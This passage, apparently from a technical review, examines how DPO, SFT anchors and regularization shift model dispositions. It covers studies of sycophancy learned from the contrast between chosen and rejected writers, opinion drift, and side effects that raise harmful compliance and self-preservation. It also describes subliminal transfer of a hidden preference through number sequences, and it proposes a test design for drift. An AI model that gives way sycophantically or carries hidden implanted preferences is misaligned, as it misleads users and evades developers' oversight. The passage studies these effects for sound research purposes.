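| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1% | OLMo-2-7B | 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.2% | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
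| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

(The paper's main text gives 35% for the first student, the figure used earlier.)

The second row is the most surprising, because Qwen3-14B gives way less often than the student did before training, yet the student that learned to prefer its responses gave way 36.5% of the time. This would make sense if DPO teaches the student the difference between the two writers rather than the behaviour of either one. When one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is log p_C(y) − log p_R(y), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected writers give to a response y. Qwen3-14B gives way about nine times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student seems to have extended that difference to conversations outside the training data.

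An anchor on the chosen responses instead pulls the student towards p_C. If the student also picked up the writer's disposition this way, the anchor would lower its rate towards 5% in the second row and raise it towards 27% in the fourth, where DPO had almost no effect. No one has tested this prediction, and the evidence is mixed. SFT on the chosen responses of the full Olmo 3 dataset produced a rate of 21.3%, higher than the rate for Qwen3-32B, which wrote about half of those responses. The other half came from a varied pool of models, some of which may give way more often.

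A supervised term does not reliably prevent this drift. ORPO, which has one, reached 44.1%. The IPO run reached 42.4%, and it probably had one too, because its settings include a weight of 1 for a parameter that controls an NLL term in TRL, a popular training library. These runs don't show how the rate would have changed without the term. ORPO also used eight times DPO's learning rate, and 27% of the IPO model's second answers contained no readable choice.

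The choice of objections matters to anyone designing a similar test. Besides the 11 objections behind the headline figures, Blank and colleagues tried six that named a specific wrong answer. The model gave way to these 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so a developer who had used only those six would have concluded that nothing had changed.

The second is the amount of data. Students trained on random samples of the pairs by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B reached 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000, so a small pilot run would have missed most of the effect. Blank and colleagues screened the data by comparing each pair's effect on the model's internal activations with the change seen after DPO, but removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

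### Which stage of training changes a disposition

DPO does not always make a model more sycophantic. In Tülu 3, another open model that Blank and colleagues examined, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during the official DPO stage. When they replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) attribute most changes in a model's expressed opinions to SFT. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and the death penalty, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They measured drift on a topic as the change in the average probability of each label.

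SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, instead raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets' own leanings. Among examples on the study's topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. An anchor on general instruction data is also SFT, so it could move the model towards the opinions expressed in that data while preserving the skills the developer wants to protect.

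Preference training on two standard datasets had less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal to none. This seems to understate the drift on some topics. On climate action, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, compared with 0.38 from SFT. Bhatia and colleagues cite a later post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), as evidence of the same pattern in safety behaviour.

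The researchers suspected that preference training changed little because the chosen and rejected responses in standard datasets mostly take the same position. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The table shows how the probability of the preferred position on immigration changed for the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat.

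| Preferred position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |

These results are not a fair comparison of the three algorithms, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two. The results also depend on the starting model. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO. The paper lists identical changes for Llama and Qwen in this condition, so at least one set must be wrong. But the reported changes don't fit the conclusion that PPO largely preserves the opinions acquired during SFT.

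*Value Drifts* also gives an unreliable account of β, stating that a smaller value keeps a DPO model closer to its reference and a larger one permits more drift. This contradicts the derivation of DPO and the measurements by Rafailov and colleagues, and the paper itself reports the opposite relationship for the corresponding coefficient in PPO. The passage is therefore not a good reason to lower β to protect a model's opinions.

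The two studies' results are more consistent than they appear. In both, preference training strongly changed a disposition when the two sides of the pairs differed in it, and usually had less effect when they did not. The studies differ in whether the contrast was visible in the data. An audit can find pairs that take opposite positions on immigration, but it could not find the difference in sycophancy between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, because the responses contained no examples of it.

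### Drift from training on nothing in particular

Some of the drift may come from fine-tuning itself, whatever the data. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to strengthen one trait at a time in three models and measured the effect on 23 other traits. The traits included cooperation, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. The SFT runs trained on 50 example answers per trait. A judge model scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the scores to log-odds and measured changes in standard deviations.

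On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some of these side effects would be hard to guess. For example, SFT on cooperative answers raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and SFT on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

As a control, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on datasets of the same form that targeted no trait. Qwen3.5-9B's score for caring about the user still fell by 0.34, and its score for complying with harmful requests rose by 0.15. Both scores moved further in the same directions across the runs that targeted other traits, with average changes of −0.99 and +0.56.

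The pattern of these average changes closely matched the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, with a rank correlation of 0.88. One explanation is that almost any further fine-tuning undoes part of what a model learned in post-training. A developer who sees a model refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO therefore cannot assume that the preferences caused the drop.

The source of the neutral text also affected the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, three different models wrote neutral training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Qwen3-8B wrote the data, Llama's traits moved closely in the direction of Qwen's (a correlation of 0.90). The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38 for a Nemotron model, which was no better than chance. Anchor text from another model may therefore change a model's dispositions even when the text looks unrelated to them, which is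 another reason to use the model's own samples.

None of these runs used a preference loss, and each combination of trait, method and model was run only once. The side effects of SFT resembled those of GRPO only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.42), so the specific side effects may not carry over to DPO. Predicting them without training is even harder. The best predictor of one model's side effects under SFT was the same experiment on the other two models, with a rank correlation of 0.71, while forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached only about 0.35.

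### When regularization strengthens a hidden preference

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a case where holding a model closer to its starting point during training makes it drift more, even though this seems like an obvious protection against drift. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 25,800 of these sequences.

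When training updated all the weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits each weight matrix's update to a few directions, the rate reached 87% at the most restrictive setting. Penalising the size of the update had a similar effect. With 10,000 sequences and a larger adapter, a penalty raised the rate from 0% to about 80%.

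Another of their experiments used DPO. Feng and colleagues took existing preference datasets and scored each pair by how much an instruction s to love owls shifted a model towards the chosen response:

[log π(y+|x, s) − log π(y−|x, s)] − [log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x)]

The researchers kept high-scoring pairs and trained a student, a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, on them without the instruction. On 15,000 pairs of ranked Reddit answers, the student hardly acquired the preference at β = 0.02. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made the preference stronger at every adapter size.

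Their explanation is that regularization favours simple solutions. A single change, such as a liking for owls, may account for many examples at once, and is a simpler update than fitting each example separately. Training on new sequences strengthened the preference much more than repeating old ones did, which fits this explanation.

For each setting, however, they report the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly, so the results show that such transfer can happen but not how often it does. The hidden traits were mostly simple preferences, and an NLL anchor was not among the regularizers. By contrast, Azarbal and colleagues and Kaczér and colleagues both found that a KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment. Given these mixed results, a developer can't infer from a small KL divergence or a high β that a particular disposition is unchanged.

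Feng and colleagues also recommend testing a preference in more than one way. When they asked student models for their favourite animal in one word, many answered "Qwen", the name of the underlying model. But the same students mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to unrelated everyday questions.

### A test for drift

These studies suggest how to test whether an anchor protects untrained behaviour. The developer chooses the behaviours and decides how to score them before seeing any results. With 24 traits and a 5% significance level, about one would appear to change by chance alone, so it is better to name two or three primary behaviours and treat the rest as exploratory. Each primary behaviour should start at a rate well away from 0% and 100%, so that it can rise or fall, and the developer should test it with both direct and indirect questions.

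The developer then trains the following arms from the same checkpoint. The middle three and the starting model form the four-arm design from the previous section.

| Arm | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Full loss on neutral pairs | Drift from training as such |
| Preference loss alone | Drift that the anchor is supposed to prevent |
| Anchor alone | Drift that the anchor text causes |
| Preference loss and anchor | Drift under the actual recipe |
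| Full loss with labels swapped | Whether the drift depends on which side is chosen |

For the neutral pairs, the model that wrote the real chosen responses can write both responses, and a coin toss can decide which one counts as chosen. The comparisons then contain nothing consistent to learn, but the text keeps that model's style. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels is another useful test, because drift that comes from the contrast between the two responses should reverse, as it did for Blank and colleagues. But swapping can also damage the model. Their student with swapped labels scored only 39.3% on MMLU and often failed to give a readable answer, so this arm is not a fair test of capabilities.

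The arms should be compared at the same improvement on the intended task, as well as at the same number of steps. Suppose plain DPO has raised the win rate by 3 points at step 200, with a 20% rate of giving way, and by 6 points at step 400, with a 30% rate. An anchored run has gained only 3 points by step 400, with a 20% rate. Compared at step 400, the anchor seems to have prevented 10 points of drift. But both runs have the same rate of giving way at a gain of 3 points, so the developer could have got the same result by stopping DPO at step 200. Saving checkpoints throughout each run makes both comparisons possible. If an arm never reaches the required gain, the developer should report that instead of its low drift.

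Every trained arm needs several seeds. Blank and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.9 points for Olmo 3 after DPO, but this covers only the sampling of answers, not the variation between training runs. If training runs varied as much as they did in Yuan's financial experiment, where the standard deviation was 7.7 points, a developer would need about ten seeds per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between anchored and unanchored training.

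Failing to find a change in a behaviour does not show that it stayed the same. The developer should set a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points either way, and claim that the behaviour was preserved only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. In the same example, eight seeds give a 95% interval of about ±6.4 points around the average change, so even an estimate of exactly zero would be inconclusive with a 5-point tolerance.

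The results should include likelihoods alongside the sampled behaviour. For the training pairs, a developer can report the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference model. For the test prompts, a developer can record the log-likelihood of the starting model's own answers and the probability of the unwanted answer. Feng and colleagues measured the probability of the unwanted answer by giving the student the start of a sentence, such as "My favorite animal is the", and reading off the probability of the next word. This probability changed before the sampled answers did. It can also detect rare behaviour that sampling misses, since an answer the model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples.

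Likelihood and behaviour must both be measured, since refusals rose in the filtered runs by Razin and colleagues even though the chosen refusals lost likelihood. If the chosen likelihood holds steady while a primary behaviour moves beyond its tolerance, the anchor has preserved the likelihood of its own text but not the model's wider behaviour. The arm trained with the anchor alone then shows whether the anchor's text contributed to the change.
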